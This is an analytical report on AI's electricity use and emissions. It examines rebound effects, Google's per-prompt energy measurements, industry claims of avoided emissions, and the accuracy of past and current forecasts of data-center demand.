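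Which case applies depends on the improvement. Better cooling saves electricity but barely changes the cost of chips, so the rebound should be small. Better software can reduce both. If a new version of an AI model needs half as much chip time to answer a question, it halves the electricity and the number of chips needed per answer. That nearly halves the total cost, so an elasticity just above 1 is enough for backfire. A new chip can fall anywhere between the two, depending on its price.

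Other claims do conflict. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, describes efficiency gains as "systematically reinvested" in expanding markets, with a net increase in resource use. It also equates the rebound effect with the Jevons paradox, although a 20% rebound still leaves most of the saving. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, companies would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider use. Koomey, by contrast, wants planners to consider scenarios in which AI's electricity use falls. These views differ on future demand, and the formula can't show which is right.

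The evidence that each side usually cites can't show whether more efficient computing lowers energy use. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. But shipments could have grown because AI models had become more useful, and they might have grown even faster if the chips had not improved.

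Electricity use in the 2010s doesn't show whether the Jevons paradox applies to computing, although people who doubt the paradox often cite that decade. Electricity per workload fell about as fast as the number of workloads grew, so total use stayed roughly flat. That total is consistent with a rebound of zero, if efficiency caused none of the growth in workloads, and with a rebound slightly above 100%, if it caused all of it.

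### A plateau for training

In 2022 a group of Google researchers made a specific prediction about efficiency and AI. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, expected this to happen before 2030 if everyone in the field adopted four practices:

- **Model:** choose designs that need 5 to 10 times less computing for the same quality.
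- **Machine:** use chips made for machine learning, which do 2 to 5 times as much work per watt.
- **Mechanization:** use efficient cloud data centers, which reduces energy use by a factor of 1.4 to 2.
- **Map:** put the work where electricity is cleanest, which reduces emissions by a further factor of 5 to 10.

To test the practices, they compared ways of training a language model to match the quality of the Transformer, a 2017 design that most later language models build on. By 2021, the best combination used 83 times less energy and caused 747 times less carbon dioxide than an ordinary setup in 2017.

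They had good reason to distrust alarming extrapolations. A widely cited 2019 study estimated that one automated search for a better model design, run at Google, caused 284 tons of emissions. The true figure was 3.2 tons. The study assumed older chips and an average data center, which inflated the estimate by a factor of about 5. It also assumed that Google ran the search on full-size tasks instead of small ones, which inflated it by another factor of 19.

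Patterson and colleagues also relied on their estimate that machine learning used a stable 10–15% of Google's energy, based on one week of April in each of three years. But Google's total energy use was rising by at least 20% a year, so with a stable share, machine learning's use was doubling every four years or faster.

Google's total electricity use has since almost tripled, from 15.4 TWh in 2020 to 43.6 TWh in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. It grew by an average of about 20% a year until 2024, then by 37% in 2025. Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, more than double their use in 2022, and S&P Global (2026) attributes the increase largely to AI. Even if machine learning still took only 15% of Google's total, it would have used 6.5 TWh in 2025, compared with at most 2.3 TWh in 2020.

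Google's computing grew much faster than its electricity use. The company reported in 2025 that its data centers delivered over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. Since its electricity use nearly tripled, that implies roughly 17 times as much computing.

None of this directly tests the prediction, which covered only carbon emissions from training, across the whole field. Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). But that figure credits Google for the clean energy it buys, a credit that Patterson and colleagues left out of their main calculations. Emissions from Google's suppliers rose by 25%, and *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's overall emissions reached a record.

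More direct evidence comes from *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which found that the impacts of training were still growing despite measures to reduce its carbon footprint. Replacing hardware frequently can save electricity, but it increases the emissions and metal use from manufacturing. The prediction has been wrong so far, though it could still come true by 2030.

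The 83-fold saving was for a model of the same quality, but AI companies went on to train better models. Koomey says AI researchers "plowed all efficiency gains back" into better performance. Patterson and colleagues had suggested that the stable share might partly reflect fixed budgets, which encourage people to use computing efficiently, but those budgets have since grown enormously.

### A quarter of a watt-hour

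Google later measured how much electricity it uses to answer people's questions. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, studied the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, in May 2025:

1. They identified every AI model behind the app, including small ones that sort and rank prompts.
2. They measured the power of the machines running each model, including processors, memory and machines that stood idle in reserve.
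3. They added cooling and other overhead, using Google's PUE of about 1.09.
4. They divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it answered.
5. They ranked the models by energy per prompt, found the one that answered the middle prompt, and reported its average.

The result was 0.24 watt-hours (a watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 58% of that energy. Counting only those chips, and only in the most efficient data centers, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

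Other estimates for a chatbot prompt range more widely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT in June 2025 without explaining the method, and the research group Epoch AI estimated 0.3. De Vries estimated about 3 watt-hours in 2023. Some of that tenfold gap reflects real progress, but differences in method also contribute. Two benchmarks of the same open model, Llama 3.1, differ by a factor of six.

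Elsworth and colleagues also found that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. That implies almost 8 watt-hours for the median prompt in May 2024, more than twice de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT the year before. Google's service had therefore started out very inefficient, and Google probably can't repeat a gain that large every year.

Better models account for a factor of 23, and keeping machines busier for a factor of 1.4. Together these make 32, which leaves almost nothing for new chips. Several changes to the models help:

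- **Mixture of experts:** the model uses only the parts of itself that a prompt needs.
- **Quantization:** the chips calculate with less precise numbers.
- **Distillation:** a large model trains a smaller one, which then answers the users.
- **Speculative decoding:** a small model drafts the answer and the large model checks it.

Hardware improves much more slowly. Kim and colleagues cite efficiency gains of 30% a year for leading AI chips, which is close to the average for all computers since 2000. Recent gains in AI have come mostly from software. Software gains lower nearly the whole cost of an answer, so they carry the greatest risk of backfire.

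The 0.24 watt-hour figure covers only text prompts, not images or video, and excludes training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's device. It is also a median, so it doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 watt-hours and 10% used 100 times as much, the median would still be 0.24 watt-hours, but the average would be about 2.6. Total energy use is the number of prompts multiplied by the average, not the median.

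A median prompt also uses a very small share of the electricity in Google's data centers. People would have to send 4.8 billion such prompts a day to use even 1% of it. Google was still citing the May 2025 measurement in the summer of 2026, with a warning that energy per prompt may change as models and users' behavior change.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that reportedly ran more efficiently than similar models from OpenAI and Google and cost much less to develop. Koomey, who was about to publish a report on electricity demand, added a note that innovations like DeepSeek's could lead to large efficiency gains and reduce AI's future electricity demand "compared to previous expectations".

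Expectations for data centers' electricity use did not fall after DeepSeek's release. LBNL's June 2026 projection for US data centers in 2028 was near the middle of the range it had published a month before the release. Data centers' electricity use and the largest technology companies' spending both kept growing quickly.

Total electricity use would probably have grown without DeepSeek, because companies had already ordered chips and begun building data centers before January 2025. The growth is therefore not clear evidence of the Jevons paradox. Nobody knows how much less computing people would have used if the model had never appeared, so the rebound can't be measured.

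The shortage of chips may affect energy use more than the price of an answer does. According to Koomey, companies in the early years of the AI boom bought all the AI equipment they could get, regardless of efficiency. When customers are waiting for computing, a model that needs a tenth as much computing frees chips for other work, and those chips keep using electricity. The rebound is then close to 100% even if prices never change. An efficient model reduces electricity use only once companies install fewer chips or leave them idle, and there is no sign of that yet in the spending figures.

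DeepSeek could still matter in the way Koomey suggested. In an August 2026 talk to Ohio manufacturers, Koomey again listed smaller models among the trends that could hold down demand, along with single-purpose chips and less precise calculations. He also listed agents as a trend that is raising demand.

### Ten times less per task

The pattern is similar across the industry. According to the IEA, energy use per AI task is falling tenfold a year, faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If these data centers had used all their electricity for the same kind of task in both years, and each task had needed a tenth of the energy in 2025, they would have done 15 times as many tasks as in 2024.

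Growth in the number of users explains only part of that increase. The main AI companies reported that their active users had tripled over the previous year, which would mean five times as much computing per user. Some of the electricity went to training, which doesn't depend directly on the number of users.

The kinds of tasks changed as well, and even a small shift toward video, long reasoning or agents has a large effect on average energy per task. If 2% of tasks switched from a simple reply to something that used 500 times as much energy, which is within the IEA's range for these uses, the average would rise 11-fold, enough to cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency.

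Some of this growth is rebound, since a company that couldn't afford to run an agent for an hour at 2024 prices may be able to now. But many agents would have been useless in 2024 at any price because the models made too many mistakes, so the growth they cause comes from improvements in the models rather than lower prices.

Mixing up the two causes can produce a convincing but wrong elasticity. The AI companies' revenue rose fivefold over the year. If they did 15 times as much computing, their customers paid about a third as much for each simple task or its equivalent. Treating the whole increase in computing as a response to the lower price gives an elasticity of about 2.5, which would mean backfire whenever the whole cost of computing falls. But the calculation gives the price cut credit for every new user and every improvement in the models. (It also combines the revenue of a few companies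 with the electricity of all AI-focused data centers.)

### What would identify a rebound

Energy per task is useful for comparing two services that do the same job, or for estimating how much energy one person's queries use. Total use also depends on how many tasks people run, how demanding those tasks are and how much model training developers do. If energy per task falls by 90%, total use may fall, stay flat or rise, so the drop can't show whether there has been a rebound.

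Company estimates of avoided emissions have a similar gap. Brandt writes that efficient hardware and software, together with clean energy, avoided 58 million tons of emissions in 2025, and that Google's footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. The estimate compares actual emissions with a scenario in which Google took no action. If that scenario includes the same amount of computing on inefficient machines, it assumes no rebound, even though Google would surely have done less computing at several times the cost.

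To measure a direct rebound, researchers would need the following from an AI company, for months before and after an efficiency gain:

- the number of tasks of each kind, and their average energy use rather than the median
- the electricity used for training, recorded separately
- the prices customers paid, and the dates on which they changed
- the quality of the answers, to tell a cheaper service from a better one

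The best case to study would be a price cut on a model whose answers stayed the same. If the company gave the lower price to some customers a few months before others, the difference in their use would give a fair estimate of the elasticity of demand. Researchers would also have to subtract any work that customers had moved from a rival's model, because that isn't new demand.

Companies don't always pass savings from efficiency on to customers. Koomey says that AI services now sell for far less than they cost to deliver, but that this is changing. A company that loses money on each query may use an efficiency gain to reduce its losses instead of its prices, which gives customers no new reason to use more. If prices rise as companies stop selling below cost, use could fall even as efficiency improves.

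Indirect rebounds are harder to find, because people can spend the money they save on computing anywhere in the economy. For wider effects like these, Koomey (2026) recommends in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released* consistent test cases that measure energy use and economic activity before and after an organization adopts an AI system. He thinks no one can know in advance whether the net long-term effect will be an increase or a decrease.

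The direct effect should be easier to measure. Google already records the electricity use and number of prompts for each model behind Gemini, which is most of the data needed to measure the effect.

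## Has computing delivered the energy savings promised elsewhere in the economy?

Technology companies have long argued that computing saves more energy in other industries than it uses. A video call can replace a flight, and software can plan shorter routes for trucks or turn down the heating in an empty office. If the companies are right, total energy use could fall even while data centers use more electricity.

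Most of these claims are about greenhouse gas emissions rather than energy. Analysts measure these emissions in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. They then divide the emissions that computing avoids elsewhere by the emissions it causes, so a ratio of 5 means that computing avoids five tons for each ton it causes.

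### How analysts calculate a saving

Bieser and Hilty (2018), in *Indirect Effects of the Digital Transformation on Environmental Sustainability*, describe the industry's usual method. In simplified form, it is:

**Avoided emissions = baseline × adoption × saving per use × (1 − rebound)**

The baseline is what an activity would emit if nobody used the new technology. Adoption is the share of people or companies that use it, and the saving per use is the share of emissions each user avoids. Rebound is the part of the saving lost to extra use.

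Suppose trips to hospitals would cause 10 million tons of emissions a year without online appointments. If 30% of patients use them, they replace half of those patients' trips, and rebound cancels 20% of the saving, the net saving is 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 1.2 million tons. Errors in these estimates also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates the baseline, adoption and the saving per use by 25% each will get almost double the right answer.

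Analysts must also judge which technologies to include and how much credit to give computing. Bieser and Hilty point out that industry studies look for uses that reduce emissions and mostly leave out those that raise them, such as printers that lead people to use more paper. Software produces most of the savings in a smart heating system, but a wind farm that needs software to connect to the grid also needs turbines, so it is harder to say how much of its savings to credit to computing.

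Bieser and Hilty tested how much such choices matter by recalculating the consultancy Accenture's estimate for Switzerland. Accenture had found that ten uses of computing could avoid 15.9 million tons of emissions in 2030, a third of the country's domestic emissions in 2015. Bieser and Hilty assumed lower adoption, smaller savings per use, higher rebound and less credit for computing, and got 4.0 million tons, with a range of 1.0 to 11.3 million. They expected computing itself to emit about 2.5 million tons. The ratio of savings to emissions could therefore range from 0.4 to 4.5, and at the low end computing adds more emissions than it avoids.

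### Smaller footprints and larger promises

The best-known worldwide forecasts come from the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an association of technology and telecommunications companies. The nonprofit Climate Group wrote the first, *SMART 2020* (2008), for GeSI, with analysis by McKinsey. GeSI published an update in 2012 and a third forecast, *#SMARTer2030* (2015), for which Accenture did the analysis.

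| Forecast | For the year | ICT's own emissions (billion tons) | Promised savings (billion tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART 2020 (2008) | 2020 | 1.43 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| SMARTer2020 (2012) | 2020 | 1.27 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| SMARTer2030 (2015) | 2030 | 1.25 | 12.1 | 9.7 |

ICT's own emissions can be scored for 2020. GSMA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the mobile operators' trade association, puts them at about 0.76 billion tons, including manufacturing. The 2008 forecast was therefore 1.9 times the outcome and the 2012 forecast 1.7 times. The Climate Group had expected emissions to grow by about 4% a year from 2007, but by GSMA's count they rose only 6% in total between 2010 and 2020. (Researchers who count more of the supply chain get much higher totals for ICT, and some of those would put the 2008 forecast close to the outcome.)

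The promised savings are much harder to check. McKinsey had listed ways to cut world emissions by 21.9 billion tons by 2020. From that list, The Climate Group counted 7.8 billion tons of cuts in which computing would play a major role. The largest parts were smarter power grids (2.0 billion), buildings (1.7 billion) and freight (1.5 billion). All three also require equipment and management that the technology industry doesn't provide.

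World emissions offer a rough check. The Climate Group expected 51.9 billion tons in 2020 if nobody acted, or about 44 billion with the full 15% savings from computing. GSMA's figures imply that the world emitted about 54 billion tons that year, even though the pandemic had cut travel. Computing may still have saved something, because emissions might otherwise have been higher, but a 15% cut isn't visible in the world total.

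GeSI raised the promised savings in 2015 by assuming very fast adoption. It expected telework in rich countries to rise from 5% in 2015 to 80% in 2030, citing the Hype Cycle, a chart by the research firm Gartner. Bieser and Hilty warn against this use of the chart, which tracks a technology's maturity and the public's expectations rather than how many people use it. GeSI based other assumptions on what it calls "team analysis", including that better monitoring of livestock and their diets could cut the methane from their digestion by 65% on farms that adopt it. The methane assumption accounts for 0.7 billion tons of the savings.

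GeSI's total also includes 1.8 billion tons of reductions from adding wind and solar power to the grid. The UN's climate science panel had already counted those reductions in the forecast GeSI used as its baseline. GeSI disclosed the overlap and gave 10.3 billion tons as the true reduction from that baseline, but it used the larger figure for its headline claims of a 20% cut and a ratio of nearly 10.

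GeSI's later estimate was much lower. In its *Key Messages*, greater use of seven existing applications saves nearly twice as much as the growth in ICT's emissions up to 2030, whereas the earlier estimate was ten times ICT's whole footprint. A more optimistic scenario does put the savings at 15% of world emissions. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, still uses GeSI's 2015 figure on its website, where it says digital technology could avoid up to 12,080 million tons of emissions by 2030.

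### A thousand commuters

Telework shows how much the answer depends on what analysts include. The Climate Group expected telework to cut emissions by 0.26 billion tons in 2020. It assumed that teleworkers would drive 80% less for work but 20% more for other reasons, and that their homes would produce 15% more emissions.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 workers who could each work from home four days a week. The figures in this example are invented, except for The Climate Group's percentages. Commuting by car emits 1.8 tons per worker a year (40 kilometers a day for 225 days, at 0.2 kilograms per kilometer), and driving outside work emits the same amount. Each worker's home emits 3 tons a year, and each worker's share of the office emits 1 ton.

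| Assumption added at each step | Saving (tons a year) |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 workers drive to work and now stay home four days a week | 1,440 |
| 300 of them already worked from home or commuted without a car | 1,008 |
| Half of the other 700 choose to telework | 504 |
| Those 350 drive 20% more outside work | 378 |
| Their homes produce 15% more emissions | about 220 |
| The company also gives up the office space they no longer need | about 500 |

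Using a realistic baseline cuts the claimed saving by 30%, even before accounting for changes in behavior. The other deductions reduce it to 15% of the original claim, or 35% if the company also shrinks its office. If workers' commutes were half as long, each worker would avoid 0.72 tons of emissions from commuting but add 0.36 tons from other driving and 0.45 tons at home, so emissions would rise slightly unless the office shrank.

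Office space therefore matters a great deal, and The Climate Group was generous in estimating the savings from it. It assumed a 60% cut in emissions at 80% of office buildings, which would reduce total office emissions by 48%. But it expected only 30–40% of workers in developed countries to telework, and at four days a week they would leave at most 32% of desks empty. It also noted that employers save little space when people work from home fewer than three days a week.

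GeSI's 2015 forecast for telework and virtual meetings was higher, at 0.40 billion tons, and its published assumptions list no separate deduction for home energy or extra trips. It took its main figure, a 53% cut in daily vehicle travel, from an ITIF report that cited a 2003 working paper.

Evidence about real teleworkers points to a smaller benefit. The Climate Group cites a UK Department for Transport study in which teleworkers cut their commuting mileage by 48–77%, but their total mileage, including extra domestic travel, fell by 11–19%. This saving is worthwhile for teleworkers, but it covers only travel, and only 1–2% of the US workforce teleworked in 2005.

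### Has anyone measured the total?

Nobody has measured how much energy computing saves across the economy. Avoided energy use, such as a trip someone didn't take, can't be metered the way a data center's electricity can. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the technology, and that gets harder as computing spreads, because few people can say how they would work or shop if the internet had never existed.

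Estimates of the total savings have reached opposite conclusions. In a study described by Bieser and Hilty, Skip Laitner and colleagues compared the US economy before and after the arrival of semiconductors and concluded that by 2006 semiconductors were avoiding 20% of US electricity use. The result depends on what they assumed the economy would have been like without new semiconductor technology. If it would have been smaller, it would have used less electricity anyway, and semiconductors would have saved less.

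Hilty and other researchers had earlier built a model for the European Commission that simulated how computing would affect transport, energy, goods and waste from 2000 to 2020. In the simulation, computing increased some emissions and reduced others by roughly the same amount. The model allows one change to affect another, such as easier travel leading to more travel, while GeSI's method mostly adds up separate savings. A later check with updated data supported the original result, but it was also a simulation.

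Companies' own estimates vary just as much. Bieser and Hilty list the ratios telecommunications companies have published of the emissions their services avoid to the emissions they cause. Swisscom reported 0.99 for 2016, Deutsche Telekom reported 1.33, and the Japanese company NTT reported 12. These companies run similar businesses, so most of the difference probably comes from their estimation methods. Bieser and colleagues (2024) cite a GSMA estimate, also modeled, that mobile connections enabled emissions savings in 2018 larger than Russia's yearly emissions.

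Smart meters, which show households how much electricity they use, have at least been tested in field trials. Malmodin and Coroamă reviewed these in 2016 and found that trials with more households tended to find smaller savings. Small trials may attract volunteers who already want to save energy. Multiplying a small trial's result by the number of homes in a country would overestimate the savings, and GeSI's and Accenture's worldwide totals depend on this kind of extrapolation.

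### What AI could save

The IEA made a more cautious estimate for AI in 2025. According to its *AI and climate change*, widespread use of existing AI applications could avoid 1,400 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2035. Axios reported in *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) that this would be about 5% of energy-related emissions. The estimate covers industry, transport and buildings, and leaves out future scientific breakthroughs.

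The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* scales up case studies to whole sectors. It estimates that light industry, such as electronics manufacturing, would save 8% of its energy by 2035. Better routes and driving would improve vehicles' efficiency by 5–10%, and better control of heating and air conditioning would save around 10% in buildings that already have a digital management system. The IEA assumed that companies and governments would overcome many of the barriers to adoption, but it allowed for regions that lack digital infrastructure.

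The savings would be four times data centers' emissions in the IEA's base case for 2035, and three times in its fastest-growth case. A quarter to a third of the savings would therefore be enough to offset the emissions of all data centers, including those that do no AI work. This is a far easier target than GeSI's, but the IEA warned that there was "currently no momentum" behind widespread adoption and that, without better conditions, the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Rebound could also cancel the savings, for example if self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport.

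A year later, the IEA found that the energy sector was still not taking full advantage of AI. Energy companies said their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. They also had fragmented data and worried about privacy and cybersecurity. Policies to promote AI in the energy sector covered less than half of the world's energy demand. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this with the construction of AI data centers, whose capacity had more than tripled in 18 months.

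The IEA estimated in 2026 that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030, though much of the saving would be fuel rather than electricity. But the IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could cancel most or all of the saving even if adoption goes well.

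### Five to ten percent

In late 2023, Google began saying that AI could help cut world greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10% by 2030. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof* reports that the claim appeared in an article co-written by Google's chief sustainability officer and then spread through the press and some academic papers. World emissions are about 54 billion tons a year, so the cut would be 2.7–5.4 billion tons a year. That is two to four times the IEA's estimate for 2035, though Google's claim covers all greenhouse gases and the IEA's covers only carbon dioxide.

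According to Euronews (2026), researchers traced the number to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which extrapolated from its experience with clients. Companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions are probably more willing to change than most, so their results are a poor guide to the whole world. Google commissioned and co-authored BCG's later report on the subject, according to BCG's *How AI Can Speedup Climate Action*, so that report was not an independent check either.

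Critics have begun to compare such promises to carbon offsets, which let a company keep polluting by paying for reductions elsewhere. A 2025 article summarized by the website illuminem warned that AI's climate promise could remain an "overhyped offset" unless the industry switched quickly to clean power.

The most detailed critique, *The AI Climate Hoax* by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), examined 154 claims that companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions including the IEA made about AI's climate benefits. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. The rest relied on sources such as company reports, news articles and unpublished papers.

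*Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, a summary by CAAD, one of the campaign groups promoting the work, concludes that 74% of the claims are "unproven". That conclusion goes beyond the count, which shows only what the claims cited. A company can measure a real saving without publishing it in a journal, and citing a published paper doesn't prove a saving, since the paper may contain only a projection. Environmental groups commissioned the study, and Google defended its method, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Still, a company that wants credit for cutting a tenth of the world's emissions should be able to show its calculations.

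Joshi's more important finding is that most of the claimed benefits come from traditional AI, such as programs that forecast demand or detect leaks. Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* attributes most of the harm to generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Joshi found no example of a consumer system such as ChatGPT or Gemini leading to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Even if the IEA's savings are achievable, they may not depend on most of the data centers that companies are now building. Comparing those savings with the whole industry's emissions treats the savings from much smaller programs as a benefit of chatbots.

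### From one building to a country

Cooling and heating are easier to test than telework because the same building can be compared with itself. An owner could let AI run the equipment on randomly chosen days and use the ordinary controls on the others. With enough days in every season, the difference in metered energy use would be a fair estimate of the saving. The owner would also have to check that the rooms stayed equally comfortable and subtract the AI's own electricity use from the saving.

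Suppose the test finds a net saving of 95 megawatt-hours a year. If 10,000 similar buildings could install the system, the potential saving is 950 gigawatt-hours a year. If only 300 have installed it, the actual saving is about 28 gigawatt-hours a year, and even that assumes they all perform like the first one. Checking that assumption would require meter readings from a sample of the 300, taken after the system had run long enough for people to change their habits.

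## How should today's forecasts for 2030 and 2035 be judged?

Past forecasts of computing's electricity use give a rough idea of how wrong the current ones could be. The table shows each past forecast divided by the outcome, using the central case where the forecaster gave one. A tilde marks an approximate or interpolated value, and the outcomes for 2026 are current estimates.

| Forecast | Made | For | Method | Forecast (TWh) | Outcome (TWh) | Score |
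|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, US computing | 1999 | ~2010 | no model | 50% of US electricity | 10% at most | at least 5 |
| EPA, US | 2007 | 2011 | bottom-up | 107 | 58–68 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Andrae and Edler, world | 2015 | 2020 | data traffic | ~780 | 223 | 3.5 |
| Andrae and Edler, world | 2015 | 2025 | data traffic | ~1,520 | 485 | 3.1 |
| LBNL, US | 2016 | 2020 | bottom-up | 73 | 76–106 | 0.69–0.96 |
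| IEA, world | 2017 | 2020 | bottom-up | 200 | 223 | 0.90 |
| Belkhir and Elmeligi, world | 2018 | 2020 | fixed growth rate | 990 | 223 | 4.4 |
| The Shift Project, world | 2019 | 2025 | data traffic | 760–2,040 | 485 | 1.6–4.2 |
| Andrae, world | 2020 | 2025 | data traffic | 412 | 485 | 0.85 |
| Koot and Wijnhoven, world | 2021 | 2025 | projected from a bottom-up estimate | 260–360 | 485 | 0.54–0.74 |
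| de Vries, AI servers | 2023 | 2026 | chip output | 151–231 | 175 | 0.86–1.32 |
| IEA, world | 2024 | 2026 | mixed | 640 | ~560 | 1.14 |
| IEA, AI | 2024 | 2026 | misreading of de Vries | 90 | 175 | 0.51 |
| Gartner, AI servers | 2024 | 2026 | undisclosed | ~395 | 175 | 2.3 |

The starting figure explains more of these errors than the length of the forecast does. Belkhir and Elmeligi missed by a factor of 4.4 only two years ahead because they started from a figure that was far too high, as Gartner did in 2024. Forecasters who started with a count of machines scored between 0.54 and 1.8 three or four years ahead, with misses in both directions.

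Only two of these forecasters (Huber and Mills, and Andrae and Edler) looked ten or more years ahead, and both were at least three times too high. That fits the idea that distant forecasts are less accurate, but both also started from bad figures, so we can't tell how much each problem contributed to the errors.

The sample is small, and many of the forecasts are in it because they became famous, partly for being extreme. Several rows share a model, and all are scored against one history, a flat decade followed by a boom. The table therefore shows how large the errors can get, but not how likely an error of a given size is.

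### Putting the current figures on one basis

Smith and colleagues at LBNL project 649 TWh for the United States in 2030, with an outer range of 521 to 843 TWh. They compare this with two other leading projections: roughly 390 to 800 TWh in a February 2026 projection by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, and about 430 TWh in the IEA's 2025 study.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts global data centre electricity use at about 950 TWh in 2030. In November, the IEA's yearly World Energy Outlook put it at roughly 1,000 TWh in the scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh for 2030. BloombergNEF forecasts 2,354 TWh for 2035.

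The growth rates below all start from the same outcome estimates for 2025, 234 TWh for the United States and 485 TWh for the world.

| Projection | Area and year | TWh | Growth a year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL, June 2026 | US, 2030 | 649 (521–843) | 23% (17–29%) |
| EPRI, February 2026 | US, 2030 | about 390–800 | 11–28% |
| IEA, April 2025 | US, 2030 | about 430 | 13% |
| IEA, April 2026 | world, 2030 | 950 | 14% |
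| IEA, November 2026 | world, 2030 | about 1,000 | 16% |
| Gartner, June 2026 | world, 2030 | over 1,200 | 20% |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | world, 2035 | 2,354 | 17% |

The largest gap in the table is mostly due to the forecasts being for different years. BloombergNEF's 2,354 TWh for 2035 is about two and a half times the IEA's 950 TWh for 2030. If use grew at a constant percentage rate from 485 TWh in 2025 to BloombergNEF's figure, it would reach about 1,070 TWh in 2030, between the IEA's and Gartner's forecasts. BloombergNEF may be starting from a higher level, since it describes the increase as almost fourfold, which implies current use of around 600 TWh. From there, use would reach nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030.

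The gap between LBNL and the IEA is a real disagreement, though it is easy to miss because one figure is for a country and the other for the world. If US data centers used 649 TWh in 2030 and the world's used 950, the rest of the world would use 301 TWh, compared with 251 in 2025. That is growth of less than 4% a year for China, Europe and everyone else together. The IEA's own US figure of 430 TWh leaves 520 TWh for other countries. Adding that 520 to LBNL's 649 gives about 1,170 TWh, so LBNL's projection fits Gartner's world total much better than it fits the IEA's. (The IEA's US figure dates from 2025, and the IEA may have raised it since.)

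Smith and colleagues say the IEA's method is broadly the same as theirs and attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. But some of the difference comes from scope. LBNL's supplier of market data had no US count of custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, so LBNL counted all shipments worldwide as US shipments. This makes the US figure somewhat too high, because Google also rents out TPUs in other places, including the Netherlands and Taiwan.

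Forecasts in gigawatts are harder to compare. Utility Dive reports that estimates of US data center capacity in 2030 differ by about 100 GW, with S&P above 180 GW and BloombergNEF's main forecast at 118 GW. If data centers used half of their capacity on average, 100 GW would equal 438 TWh a year, which is more than the gap between the low and high ends of LBNL's range. But BloombergNEF's 118 GW and LBNL's 649 TWh both come to about 12% of US electricity, and they match only if data centers use 63% of their capacity on average. Some of the 100 GW spread therefore probably comes from analysts defining capacity differently.

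### Inside LBNL's 649 terawatt-hours

LBNL published its inputs, so readers can examine its forecast one assumption at a time. Each of its four sensitivity cases changes one assumption, or two related ones, and keeps the rest fixed.

| Case | What changes | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 | −11% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips shipped | 664 | +2% |
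| Low accelerator lifetime | AI servers last 4 years, not 5 | 590 | −9% |
| High inference energy | idle power is 30% of the rating, not 20%; inference servers work 30% of the time, not 20% | 782 | +21% |

AI servers use 55% of data center electricity in the reference case, or about 75% counting their share of cooling and other overhead at the national average. Installing 15% fewer AI chips would therefore cut the total by about 11%. LBNL chose 15% to allow for chips installed abroad and for further cuts in the shipment forecasts. That allowance is modest, because the supplier of those forecasts had recently cut its 2030 forecast by far more, though partly by changing the unit. If the shortfall were actually 30%, the total would be about 500 TWh, below LBNL's range.

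Shortening the assumed life of the machines from five years to four removes only 9% of the electricity, because the machines that retire early come from the year with the fewest shipments. The evidence on lifetimes conflicts. An unnamed Google engineer said that AI chips in data centers last one to three years, while Google says it still has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. LBNL assumes that operators buy the same number of machines however long they last. If operators replaced the machines that failed early, a shorter life would reduce electricity use by little or nothing.

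**Idle power and utilization** matter most. Take an inference server that draws 70% of its rated power when working and 20% when idle:

1. If it works 20% of the time, it averages 30% of its rating.
2. If idle power rises to 30%, the average rises to 38%.
3. If instead it works 30% of the time, the average is 35%.
4. With both changes, the average is 42%, which is 40% more than at the start.

LBNL puts the increase across all AI servers at 28%, partly because training servers already work most of the time. Multiplying that 28% by three quarters gives the 21% in the table. A hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed the 20% figure for idle power. If idle power were 50% instead, as other experts thought possible, the server in the example would average 54% of its rating. By the same rough arithmetic, US data centers would then use more than 900 TWh, which is above the top of LBNL's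 range.

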